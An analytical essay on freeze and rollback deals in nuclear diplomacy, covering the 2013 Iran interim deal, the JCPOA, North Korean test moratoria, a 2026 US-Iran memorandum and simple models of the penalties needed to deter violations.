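The deal capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gas at about 7,650 kilograms, the amount it already had. Some centrifuges kept producing more, but Iran agreed to convert everything above the cap into oxide powder, a form suited to making reactor fuel. The stock it could feed straight back into centrifuges therefore did not grow. This let Iran say it had never stopped enriching, while the six powers could claim to have stopped the programme's progress.

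The rollback covered the uranium that worried the six powers most. Iran had 209.1 kilograms of gas enriched to nearly 20 per cent, and the Arms Control Association estimates that 240 to 250 kilograms, if enriched further, would be enough for one weapon. Enrichment gets easier as it proceeds. By the standard formula for enrichment work, reaching 5 per cent takes roughly two-thirds of the effort needed for weapons-grade uranium, and reaching 20 per cent takes nearly nine-tenths. Diluting the gas from 20 to 5 per cent therefore undid about a quarter of the total effort but left the first two-thirds intact.

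Iran gave up comparatively little that it wanted. It had already been turning some of its 20 per cent uranium into oxide, which it needed for the Tehran reactor. Nothing had to leave the country, so the public would see no convoys or ships. Converting half the stockpile to oxide was easier to reverse than diluting the other half, because a plant could turn the oxide back into gas. Iran agreed not to build the equipment for this, and inspectors would have noticed an attempt.

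The deal let inspectors visit Natanz and Fordow every day instead of every few weeks, which shortened the time Iran would have to cheat undetected. They could visit Arak at least monthly instead of about every three months. For the first time, Iran also gave them access to its uranium mines and mills and to the workshops where it made and assembled centrifuges. Access to the workshops mattered because inspectors who only count centrifuges at declared plants will miss any made for a hidden plant.

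The 2013 deal had an unusually clear baseline because the IAEA reported on the state of the programme the day the deal took effect, so everyone had the same starting figures. The 2026 American-Iranian memorandum did not provide such figures. Under the 2013 deal, a commission of all the parties also met at least monthly to deal with disputes.

### Relief in instalments

The White House valued the sanctions relief at $6 to 7 billion. The largest part was $4.2 billion of Iran's own oil revenue, which sanctions had frozen in foreign banks. Suspending sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and the car industry could earn Iran about another $1.5 billion. Iran could also buy spare parts for its airliners, and the six powers agreed to stop pushing Iran's remaining oil customers to buy less.

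*White House* (2014), the United States Institute of Peace's copy of the American implementation plan, lists the payment dates. Iran would receive six instalments of $550 million between February 1 and July 20. It would also receive $450 million on March 1 if the IAEA confirmed that it had diluted half the required amount of enriched uranium, and another $450 million on April 15 if the IAEA confirmed that it had diluted all of it. Iran would receive the last $550 million on July 20 only if it had kept every commitment.

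This schedule limited what either side could lose if the other cheated. If Iran stopped diluting in February, it would lose $900 million, and the six powers would still hold most of the remaining money. If the six stopped paying, Iran would still have undiluted uranium and its centrifuges.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the deal a historic mistake, and many Republicans in Washington objected that Iran could keep enriching uranium while sanctions eased. The White House replied that nearly $15 billion of new oil revenue would go into restricted accounts during the six months, far more than the $4.2 billion it was releasing. On those figures, Iran still had a strong financial reason to seek a final agreement. The objection about enrichment was harder to answer, since the deal already provided for an enrichment programme in a final agreement.

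### Did Iran comply?

Iran carried out both the reversal and the halt, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014). It diluted about 108.4 kilograms of its uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent and fed another 100 kilograms into conversion. The remaining 0.7 kilograms or so were reference material and inspectors' samples. Under the halt, Iran did not enrich above 5 per cent at any declared plant, connect its cascades for higher enrichment, or advance its work at Arak.

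Negotiators missed the first deadline for a final agreement, so they extended the interim deal in July 2014 until November 24, and later until June 30, 2015. The first extension added a little more rollback. According to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), Iran agreed to make 25 kilograms of its 20 per cent oxide into reactor fuel, which would be even harder to use in a weapon. It also agreed to dilute its uranium enriched to up to 2 per cent to the natural level. In return, it got access to another $2.8 billion over four months, the same monthly rate as before.

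The IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) records that by the end of June 2015, Iran had used 57.4 kilograms of the oxide to make fuel and diluted about 4,118 kilograms of the very low-enriched uranium. It had produced 4,293 kilograms of new gas enriched up to 5 per cent and fed 4,304 kilograms into conversion, so the stock of gas stood at 7,537 kilograms. But only 260 kilograms of uranium had come out of the plant as finished powder. Most of the material was still at an earlier stage, so the cap was weaker in practice than it would seem from the amount fed in.

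The one notable dispute arose in November 2014, when the IAEA reported that Iran was feeding uranium gas into a single new IR-5 centrifuge. Iran said the deal allowed this as existing research, and the United States called the point ambiguous. Iran stopped the test. The disagreement over whether one machine counted as progress could have led to an accusation of cheating, but inspectors visiting daily had caught the test early, and both governments wanted the talks to continue.

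The deal did much less to resolve questions about Iran's past nuclear activities. In late 2014 Iran had still not given the explanations that the IAEA needed to settle two outstanding questions, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014). Iran could comply with the freeze without answering them, because inspectors had a reliable count of its declared uranium and centrifuges.

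Harris cites an estimate that the interim deal's rollback and freeze together added about three months to the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb, a modest gain. The larger benefit was probably that the programme did not grow during almost 18 months of negotiation, when Iran could otherwise have kept adding centrifuges and started the Arak reactor.

### From halt to reduction

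Iran and the six powers reached the final agreement, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, in July 2015. It provided for lifting all UN sanctions, and national and multilateral sanctions related to the nuclear programme. In exchange, Iran accepted large cuts to most of what it had frozen in 2013.

| | Mid-2015 | Under the 2015 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104 |
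| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,200 | 5,060 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 7,537 kg as gas, plus material in conversion | 300 kg in all forms |
| Highest enrichment level | 5 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
| Fordow | 696 centrifuges enriching | No enrichment for 15 years |
| Arak | Unfinished reactor, work halted | Core removed and filled with concrete, reactor redesigned |

The limit on uranium required Iran to cut its stockpile by at least 96 per cent. In December 2015 Iran sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium, so it had not always held the position it took in 2026, that its uranium would not leave "under any circumstances". But the uranium it exported in 2015 was much further from weapons grade than the uranium at issue in 2026, and Iran kept the right to make more.

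The cuts varied in how easily Iran could reverse them. Filling the Arak core with concrete made it unusable. But Iran did not have to destroy its surplus centrifuges and stored them under IAEA monitoring. The limits on centrifuge numbers were to ease after ten years and the limit on the uranium stock after fifteen, so even this rollback was partly a long pause.

Several features of the agreement made the reductions more acceptable. Iran could keep enriching uranium, although the Security Council had demanded nine years earlier that it suspend all enrichment. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* notes that the Obama administration had separated the nuclear demands and their sanctions from disputes over missiles and foreign policy. Iran could therefore expect relief for nuclear concessions alone. Israel had also decided not to strike on its own for the time being, and Congress had passed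 a law defining its role in reviewing sanctions relief.

The order of the steps also helped. Under the July 2015 agreement, Iran had to complete its main reductions before the principal sanctions were lifted, whereas the Agreed Framework had made dismantlement wait for reactors that took years to build. Iran finished those reductions by January 2016. The interim deal had sped this up by giving inspectors an accurate count of what had to be removed. It had also given each government 18 months of evidence that the other would keep a bargain, though the evidence about the United States covered only one administration.

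In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began restoring American sanctions, although Harris notes that all the parties were keeping to its terms. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another. By June 2025 it had accumulated most or all of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent that American negotiators in Islamabad would later ask it to send abroad.

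## What do the two sides exchange in a freeze-for-freeze deal?

In a freeze-for-freeze deal, each side suspends an activity that the other objects to. The coercer might cancel military exercises or hold off on new sanctions. By contrast, the United States' concessions in the Agreed Framework were fuel oil and reactors, and the six powers' main concession in the 2013 interim deal was the release of Iran's own oil money. A mutual halt usually needs no funding, and if one side cheats, the other can resume what it suspended. But neither side gives up anything it already has, and both can continue any activity the deal doesn't cover.

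North Korea, and later China and Russia, proposed a freeze-for-freeze deal for Korea. The United States rejected the idea until 2018, when President Trump accepted an informal version. In June 2026 the United States signed a written freeze-for-freeze deal with Iran, but it broke down within a month.

### From food aid to military exercises

On February 29, 2012, the United States and North Korea announced a moratorium in two separate statements. North Korea would stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at Yongbyon, and would let IAEA inspectors return to check the enrichment halt. The United States would send 240,000 tonnes of food aid. Sixteen days later, North Korea said it would launch a satellite. A satellite rocket uses much the same technology as a long-range missile. American negotiators had warned that a launch would end the deal, but neither statement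 mentioned satellites. North Korea launched the rocket in April, and the United States cancelled the food aid.

In January 2015 North Korea offered to suspend nuclear tests if the United States suspended that year's military exercises with South Korea, which the North describes as rehearsals for invasion. The State Department called the offer an implicit threat and turned it down. In 2016 North Korea carried out two nuclear tests and 24 missile tests, according to Ratner's *Don't Buy China's Peace Plan for North Korea*.

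In March 2017 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed much the same exchange under the name "double suspension". Russia endorsed it in a joint statement with China on July 4, the day North Korea first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

### Lawful exercises for banned tests

Washington mainly objected that the swap equated North Korea's nuclear and ballistic missile tests, which the UN Security Council had banned, with the exercises, which were lawful and defensive. American officials said there was "no moral equivalency" between the two, and in September 2017 Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, called the idea insulting.

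Williams (2017), in *Taking China Seriously on a North Korea Deal*, agrees that the exercises are lawful but still thinks the United States should have explored a version of the swap. A trade can benefit the side that is in the right. A lawful activity is also a better concession than an unlawful one, because the other side has no existing right to demand that it stop. The objection is stronger as a warning about precedent, since other governments may learn that they can break a ban and then win concessions for complying with it. An agreement stating that the exercises were lawful and would resume after a breach would have reduced that harm but not removed it.

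The two writers disagree about whether anyone could verify the deal, but they describe different freezes. Ratner, a former Obama administration official, describes a halt to North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, and argues that it would need far more intrusive inspections than North Korea would tolerate. Williams describes a halt to testing, and says the United States could check compliance by itself. Outsiders can verify a testing halt from abroad because seismometers detect nuclear explosions, and satellites and radar detect missile launches. A halt to the programmes is harder to verify because outsiders cannot tell as easily whether a hidden centrifuge hall is running.

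A testing halt therefore avoids the hardest verification problem by allowing most of the programme to continue. It still has some value because, as Williams points out, North Korea would have less confidence that its missiles worked without flight tests. But North Korea could keep making bomb material, and some analysts feared that it would use the time to improve other parts of the programme, such as warheads small enough to fit on a missile.

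The exercises prepare American and South Korean forces to fight together. Many American soldiers serve in Korea for only about a year, so after a year without major exercises, much of the force has never taken part in one. North Korea's weapons engineers, by contrast, stay in their jobs. A short suspension does the allies little harm, but a long one makes the trade less equal than the phrase "freeze for freeze" suggests. Williams suggests scaling the exercises down instead, by running some command exercises on computers, moving others off the peninsula, or dropping drills for killing North Korea's leaders.

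Ratner's last argument was that Washington should wait until it had a stronger bargaining position, because the Security Council had just adopted sanctions that could cut North Korea's hard-currency income by more than $800 million if states enforced them. The sanctions did get heavier during 2017, but North Korea's position also got stronger. By the end of November, it had tested three ICBMs and set off its largest nuclear explosion. A state loses more by waiting when the target's programme is advancing quickly, as North Korea's was in 2017.

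In August 2017 Williams proposed a deal that also required action from China. The United States and South Korea would scale back their March 2018 exercises only if North Korea stopped testing immediately and China spent the intervening six months tightening its enforcement of sanctions. This would have addressed Ratner's worry about losing pressure, but it would also have made the freeze depend on China, which feared North Korea's collapse more than its weapons.

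### The pause of 2018

The swap Washington had rejected took effect the following year without a written agreement. In April 2018 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, announced that he would stop testing nuclear weapons and ICBMs, saying the country no longer needed the tests. In May North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site. After meeting Kim in Singapore on June 12, Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea, calling them expensive and provocative. The statement the two leaders signed mentioned neither the tests nor the exercises.

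Kim Jong Un stopped nuclear and missile tests after North Korea had shown that it could build a powerful bomb and a missile with the range to reach the United States, so he gave up much less than he would have by stopping in early 2017. The pause limited what North Korea could learn from tests, but the country kept producing bomb material, as Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told the Senate in July 2018.

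Kim and Trump met again in February 2019, in Hanoi, to negotiate a larger deal. By North Korea's account, Kim offered to dismantle the plants at Yongbyon that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and to put the testing halt in writing. In return he wanted the United Nations to lift the sanctions that hurt the civilian economy most, nearly all of them imposed in 2016 and 2017. Trump wanted North Korea to give up enrichment outside Yongbyon as well, and his officials asked for an end to all of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The leaders left without an agreement.

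Both leaders had moved from trading small concessions to trading large ones. Kim would have lost a large part of his ability to make bomb material but kept his existing weapons and any hidden plants. Trump would have given up most of the economic pressure he needed to make Kim surrender the rest. They could have put their existing pause in writing, but each wanted something he could not get from it.

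The pause then ended in stages. North Korea resumed tests of short-range missiles in May 2019, and Trump played them down because Kim had promised to stop only long-range tests. At the end of that year, Kim said he no longer felt bound by the moratorium. North Korea tested an ICBM in March 2022, more than four years after its previous one, and the United States and South Korea returned to large field exercises that August. Each side took back its concession, as supporters of the swap had said it could. Because the concessions were so easy to reverse, the pause had not given either side much reason to think the other had changed course.

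### Stop, reduce, disarm

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, wants a freeze that would cover production as well as tests. The freeze is the first stage of his three-stage plan, after which North Korea would reduce its arsenal and finally disarm. He repeated the plan in January 2026 after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, and argued that North Korea should get something in return for the freeze. He has suggested that this could include a partial easing of sanctions.

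Lee's case rests on how quickly the arsenal is growing. In January 2026 he said North Korea was making enough material for 10 to 20 bombs a year. Outside analysts estimated in 2025 that it had assembled about 50 warheads. If both figures are right, a five-year halt would prevent the production of enough material for 50 to 100 more bombs, at least as many as North Korea already has. A freeze can therefore still be very valuable late in a programme if production is fast enough. Lee also worries that North Korea might sell material it no longer needs.

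South Korean conservatives object that rewarding a freeze would mean accepting North Korea as a nuclear power and granting sanctions relief before the North had given up a single weapon. They worry that the second and third stages would never come. The Agreed Framework lends some support to this worry, since it collapsed before North Korea had to dismantle anything.

Kim also rejected the plan. In September 2025 he said that Lee had copied it from earlier South Korean governments and that North Korea would never give up its nuclear weapons, though he was open to talks if Washington dropped its demand for denuclearisation. He objects mainly to the last stage. If Lee announces disarmament as the goal, Kim sees the freeze as the first step toward meeting a demand he refuses. Lee could drop that goal, but he would then be accepting the arsenal, as his critics at home say he has.

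Lee's proposed reward is also harder to take back than a suspended exercise. The Security Council would have to vote to restore any UN sanctions it had lifted, and Russia or China could veto the resolution. Russia used its veto in March 2024 to end the work of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. Relief that expired every six months unless the Council renewed it would avoid this problem, because a veto would then end the relief. North Korea would value such relief less, and growing trade with Russia has already reduced its need for sanctions relief. A production freeze would also require inspectors, whom North Korea expelled in 2009.

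### The American-Iranian memorandum

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding on June 17, 2026. Axios' *READ* gives a transcript of its fourteen paragraphs, which an American official read aloud to reporters. Under the freeze-for-freeze in paragraph 9, Iran would keep its nuclear programme at the "current status quo" until the two governments reached a final deal, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region during that time. The United States could keep its existing forces in place.

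Other paragraphs added a second exchange. The United States would lift its naval blockade, let Iran sell oil and release frozen Iranian funds. Iran would use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, free of charge for 60 days.

Paragraph 8 left the fate of Iran's enriched uranium to the final deal, which the two governments were to negotiate within 60 days unless they agreed to extend the talks. The minimum was down-blending inside Iran under IAEA supervision. The two sides would also "discuss the issue of enrichment". In return, the final deal would end all American and UN sanctions on a schedule still to be agreed, and provide at least $300 billion for reconstruction.

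Paragraph 13 made talks on the final deal conditional on both sides starting and continuing to carry out five other paragraphs, which covered the ceasefire, the blockade, the strait, oil sales and frozen funds. Paragraph 9, the nuclear freeze, was not one of them. Breaching the freeze therefore had no stated consequence, while a dispute over shipping could stop the nuclear talks.

*Reversal of Fortunes* (Makovsky, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), written for JINSA, a Washington group that favours a hard line on Iran, argues that the memorandum gives Iran too much, too early. It estimates that oil sales alone could bring Iran up to $70 billion a year before it had given up anything in its nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that bombing had set the programme back but could not remove Iran's ability to build a bomb, so a verifiable agreement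 with clear benefits for Iran offered the best chance of stopping Iran from building one. Both can be right about the parts they stress. The memorandum began a process that could lead to such an agreement, and it paid Iran for a first step that required no nuclear concession beyond a freeze.

Down-blending was a bigger step than the freeze, although a limited one. Mixing all of Iran's 440 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium with natural uranium would produce about 9,400 kilograms at 3.5 per cent. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium at 60 per cent has had about 98 per cent of the work needed for weapons grade, and uranium at 3.5 per cent has had a little over 60 per cent, so down-blending would undo roughly a third of the total work. Makovsky and colleagues say that three-quarters of the work is done at 3.5 per cent, which would make the setback smaller.

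*‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the nonproliferation specialist Andrea Stricker, who sees down-blending as an unnecessary step if the aim is to export or destroy the uranium. But Iran would not agree to export it. Down-blending was the largest reduction both sides could agree to, but they still disagreed about the next step. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump still seemed to want the diluted uranium shipped out, while Iran meant to keep it.

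The United States and Iran were closer on how long Iran should stop enriching. Trump suggested in June that he would accept a 15-year suspension, down from the 20 years his negotiators had sought in Islamabad and the permanent ban he had demanded at other times. Iran was open to a suspension but wanted a shorter one.

### A halt that nobody could measure

The memorandum did not define the status quo. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, compares this omission with the vague wording that led to the collapse of Iran's 2003 and 2004 suspensions. The 2004 text, for example, called for "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful. The Europeans took this to mean a permanent end to enrichment, but Iran did not. Acton sees the same fault in the 2026 promise to "discuss" enrichment.

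Acton also warned that Iran, which had been cleaning up its bombed sites since the strikes, could dig out buried uranium and call the work environmental protection. An American official told critics that "people shouldn't read too much into the language" because the two sides had unwritten understandings. Acton thought Iran was almost certain to ignore those understandings.

In *How the MOU's "Nuclear Status Quo" Negates a Good Iran Deal*, Ruhe (2026) tries to work out what the two governments probably meant. The table summarizes his interpretation, which Iran never confirmed.

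| Part of the programme | What the halt probably covered | What it may have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | No enrichment at Natanz or Fordow | Work at Pickaxe Mountain, Isfahan or hidden sites |
| Uranium stock | No moving of uranium buried at bombed sites | Uranium that Iran had already moved elsewhere |
| Centrifuges | No manufacture or research at known sites | Undeclared machines and workshops |
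| Weapon design | Nothing, since Iran denies any such work | Secret work on a bomb |

Ruhe, who is also at JINSA, wanted Washington to treat any Iranian activity related to enrichment, uranium or centrifuges at or around the declared sites as a violation. That would have given the United States a clear line, but a baseline that only one side accepts does little to help the other side comply, even if it can justify punishment. Iran had not agreed to this rule, which was so broad that even some repair and clearance work could have put Iran in breach.

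Inspectors could have settled some of these questions, but the memorandum did not require Iran to admit them. Iran had barred the IAEA from its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, and keeping inspectors out was arguably part of the status quo that Iran had promised to maintain. According to Osmonbekov, Stricker would have made restored access a condition of the memorandum. The Trump administration apparently thought it had secured access anyway. Makovsky and colleagues report that Washington said it gave the oil waivers in exchange for Iran opening the strait and inviting inspectors in. On June 24, two days after talks in Switzerland ended, a deputy Iranian foreign minister wrote that there was "no plan for access" to the attacked sites and that the final agreement would deal with inspections. The same day, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would take place,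 as Davenport recounts.

Herrera Almela, in *Four Months of War and an MoU*, adds that the memorandum did not mention centrifuges, although Iran's ability to make more enriched uranium depends on them. He expected the two sides to miss the 60-day deadline and extend the talks, which would give Iran more time to expand its programme out of sight.

Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried complex near Natanz that inspectors have never visited, illustrates the difficulty. On July 4, while the memorandum was still in force, Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported that satellite images showed activity there but little movement at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. In September, Bermudez's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier point in the site's history. Some of that work came before the memorandum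 and some may have come after it. Construction is also different from enrichment, but a status quo that included a building site could mean either that building had to stop or that it could continue at the same pace.

The 2013 interim deal with Iran had a recorded baseline and daily inspections. In 2026 nobody outside Iran knew the size or location of its surviving stock of enriched uranium, or whether Iran was adding to it. Under those conditions, the United States could not have told whether a halt was complete, partial or fake.

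### From July to December 2026

The deal collapsed and fighting resumed over the Strait of Hormuz, not the nuclear freeze. The memorandum's wording on the strait was just as vague. According to *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Krauss, 2026), Iran thought the memorandum gave it the right to manage traffic and perhaps charge tolls after 60 days. The United States disagreed and set up another shipping route along the coast of Oman, and Iran attacked ships that used it.

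The United States first retaliated about two weeks after the deal was announced, but the negotiators still met in Doha on June 30 and July 1. A larger wave of strikes began on July 7. On July 13 Trump said he was restoring the blockade, and by July 16 the United States had revoked the oil waivers. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reports that each government accused the other of breaking the deal first. An Iranian spokesman said Iran would follow a principle of "commitment for commitment" and would see no reason to keep its side of the deal if the United States continued to breach it.

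The memorandum expired on August 17, according to Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding expires* (2026). Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, called the American signature "hollow from the start" in *Islamabad MoU* (2026). The expiry ended Iran's only written commitment to the United States to freeze its programme.

Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by November, but the blockade continued and Iran still restricted the strait. On November 11, RFE/RL quoted Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, as saying that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material from the country. He said Iran had told Russia, the most likely destination, of its decision. After four months of renewed pressure, Iran still refused to export any material, which the June memorandum had not required it to do.

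The inspectors were no closer to establishing a baseline. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not go ahead under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At the IAEA board on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

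Iran's position is partly a bargaining tactic, but it also has a practical basis. If inspectors located the surviving uranium, the United States and Israel could learn where to bomb. Iran would therefore need some assurance against attack before revealing the stock, while the United States would want to see the stock before giving up the option of attacking.

In early December the two governments had no plans to meet. Ravid (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end the blockade before any direct talks, and that American officials refused to "pay a price just to get a meeting". They had accepted a similar condition in June, when paragraph 13 postponed talks on the final deal until the United States had begun lifting the blockade and allowing oil sales. Trump said he would decide on his next steps in the new year. Qatar and Pakistan were still trying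 to mediate.

### Which concessions could each side take back?

The events of July tested how quickly each government could reverse what it had given.

| Concession | Made by | How easily it could be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the blockade | United States | Quickly; Trump restored it within a month |
| Oil waivers | United States | Quickly, but Iran kept what it had earned |
| Releasing frozen funds | United States | Not once Iran had spent the money |
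| No new sanctions or forces | United States | Quickly |
| Safe passage through the strait | Iran | Quickly; Iran attacked ships within weeks |
| No enrichment at declared plants | Iran | Slowly, because the strikes had wrecked them |
| Leaving buried uranium in place | Iran | With digging that satellites might see |
| Down-blending, in a final deal | Iran | With working centrifuges and more enrichment |
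| Ending UN sanctions, in a final deal | United States and the Security Council | Only by a new vote, unless the deal restored them automatically |

Even the memorandum's critics at JINSA conceded that it did not yet oblige the United States to do anything irreversible. The main thing Washington could not take back was the money Iran earned from oil. At JINSA's figure of $70 billion a year, three weeks of sales would have earned Iran about $4 billion, though it probably earned less because shipping through the strait never returned to normal. Iran gave up nothing permanent in its nuclear programme. Its slowest concession to reverse was the halt in enrichment, because of bomb damage rather than anything in the memorandum.

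The final deal would have been less balanced. Iran could re-enrich diluted uranium once it had working centrifuges, but the United States could not restore UN sanctions by itself. The 2015 agreement had dealt with this by letting UN sanctions return if Iran broke its commitments, but Makovsky and colleagues note that the memorandum had no similar provision. Iran also had reason to fear an uneven exchange, because if it exported its uranium, it could not get it back if the United States later restored its own sanctions, as it had in 2018.

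## Does a freeze let the violator keep its gain?

A freeze leaves the target with whatever it gained by breaking an agreement. Critics say that demanding only a freeze therefore rewards the violation and encourages other states to break agreements too. Whether they are right depends on whether the violator is also punished and on what happens to its gain once the freeze is in place.

### The violator's profit

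Suppose a state can gain 40 by breaking an agreement. If it obeys, it gets neither the 40 nor any later progress. If it cheats and other states make it freeze, it keeps the 40 but gets no later progress. The state is therefore better off cheating, even if detection is certain.

To remove the profit, the others need a separate penalty, F, that they impose when they detect a breach. Cheating stops paying when

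0.8 × F > 40,

so F must exceed 50. A freeze alone imposes no such penalty. The required penalty rises quickly as detection becomes less likely, and at a 0.2 chance it is 200. Detection also has to lead to punishment. If the others punish only half of the violations they detect, the chance of paying falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the penalty must exceed 100.

Even a rollback leaves the violator some expected profit. A violator that loses the 40 whenever the others detect it still has a 0.2 chance of keeping it, which is worth 8, so the others also need to impose a penalty above 10 when they detect it. Fred Iklé made a similar argument about military responses. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), he separated measures that restore the military situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts,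 2001) explains that Iklé thought restoration alone was a weak deterrent, because the cheat could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". A violator that expects only a freeze can come out ahead even when the others catch it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, state the general rule that punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it. The punishment need not match the violation in kind or equal the harm to others. In their example, two countries start with 100 per cent tariffs and agree to cut them. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The more an agreement restrains its members, the more they can gain by cheating. Answering violations only with freezes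 may therefore be enough for agreements that few states want to break, but not for demanding ones.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes think this exaggerates the need for punishment. They argue that most violations come from vague treaties, weak administration or changed circumstances. A state that broke a rule by mistake has no gain to give up, so a halt and a clearer rule may be enough. Downs and colleagues reply that compliance looks good mainly because states choose agreements they would mostly have kept anyway. They point to the unusually ambitious naval limits that the major powers agreed in Washington in the 1920s, which several governments broke on purpose. The Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 per cent heavier than Japan announced, and a halt to shipbuilding would have left Japan with the heavier ship.

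### Paying for the halt

The objection is stronger when the coercer has to give something up in return for the freeze. In March 1983 President Reagan said that freezing American and Soviet nuclear arsenals would "reward" the Soviet Union for its military build-up and remove its incentive to negotiate reductions, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He was objecting to a build-up rather than a violation, but the reasoning is the same. The United States refused the freeze, and later treaties eliminated some missiles and cut both arsenals. This only weakly supports Reagan's argument, because the Soviet political system changed and then collapsed over the same period.

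South Koreans are having a similar argument. In September 2026 President Lee proposed easing sanctions in exchange for a North Korean freeze, and AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee urges US to ease North Korea sanctions* (2026) quotes him as calling the sanctions "not particularly effective anyway". The Korea Herald's *Freeze not enough* (2026) replied that this would reward illegal weapons development, and that economic pressure had brought Kim Jong Un to talks in the past. The United States would give up little by easing sanctions if Lee is right about them, but North Korea would also have little reason to stop building weapons in return. If the newspaper is right, sanctions relief is valuable enough that the United States should ask for more than a freeze.

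Relief worth 15 would raise the violator's expected profit from 40 to 52, and the necessary penalty from 50 to 65. But the harm that sanctions have already done also counts as a penalty. North Korea has lived under sanctions for decades, and lifting them would not repay what it lost. Another state thinking of copying North Korea would have to expect similar losses, unless it thought it could get relief much sooner.

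### When the gain shrinks

A freeze need not let the violator keep its whole gain permanently. The table shows how the violator's profit and the necessary penalty vary with the response, assuming that a violator that escapes detection keeps the full gain of 40.

| Response to a detected violation | Expected profit before any penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, with relief worth 15 | 52 | 65 |
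| Freeze | 40 | 50 |
| Freeze, with an even chance of a later rollback | 24 | 30 |
| Freeze, where the gain decays by 5.5 per cent a year | 23 | 29 |
| Full rollback | 8 | 10 |

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive power of nuclear warheads, decays by half every 12.3 years. IEER, an American research institute, calculates that an arsenal of about 10,000 American warheads needed 2.2 kilograms of new tritium a year to make up for decay. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Tritium Factor* describes a project that explored whether Washington and Moscow could stop making tritium and reduce their arsenals at the rate it decayed. A state that started with 10,000 warheads could keep about 5,000 fully supplied after 12 years by moving the remaining tritium into them.

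Decay reduces the violator's profit if a freeze prevents it from replacing what decays. Suppose the gain of 40 consists of a benefit of 2 a year for ever, and the violator values each year's benefit 5 per cent less than the previous year's (2 ÷ 0.05 = 40). If the gain decays at tritium's rate of about 5.5 per cent a year, it is worth only 2 ÷ (0.05 + 0.055), or about 19. A violator whose gain is decaying also has more reason to end the freeze. But most nuclear gains last much longer than tritium. Plutonium-239, the form most useful in bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

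Other states can also reduce the gain without the violator's consent by catching up. If the 40 came from being ahead, it disappears once they match the violator's progress. Catching up is the restoration that Iklé described, and it restarts the competition the agreement was meant to prevent. He thought deterring violations required going beyond restoration, which would involve a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and a greater risk of military competition.

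A rollback demand that fails also leaves the gain in place. Suppose, hypothetically, that the violator already holds 40 and would gain another 20 by continuing, and that a freeze demand has a 0.6 chance of success and a rollback demand a 0.1 chance. After the freeze demand, the violator can expect to hold 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60, or 48. After the rollback demand, it can expect to hold 0.9 × 60, or 54. The rollback demand would leave the violator with less only if its chance of success were above 0.2.

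This is a good argument for demanding a freeze after a violation, but demanding a freeze does not help to deter violations. If a government deciding whether to cheat expects the coercer to settle for a freeze, it has an incentive to get as far as it can before anyone notices. The coercer would like to threaten a rollback in advance and settle for a freeze afterwards, but a government that understands this will not believe the threat.

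A separate penalty could solve the problem, but it uses up punishment the coercer may need to enforce the freeze. The coercer in the earlier model could inflict harm worth 80. If it imposes a penalty of 51 for the violation regardless of what the target does next, it has only 29 left to threaten if the target refuses to freeze. The target loses 25 by freezing, so it will freeze only if it puts the credibility of that threat above 0.86, compared with 0.31 when the coercer could threaten all 80. A coercer may therefore have to choose between stopping this violator and deterring the next one.

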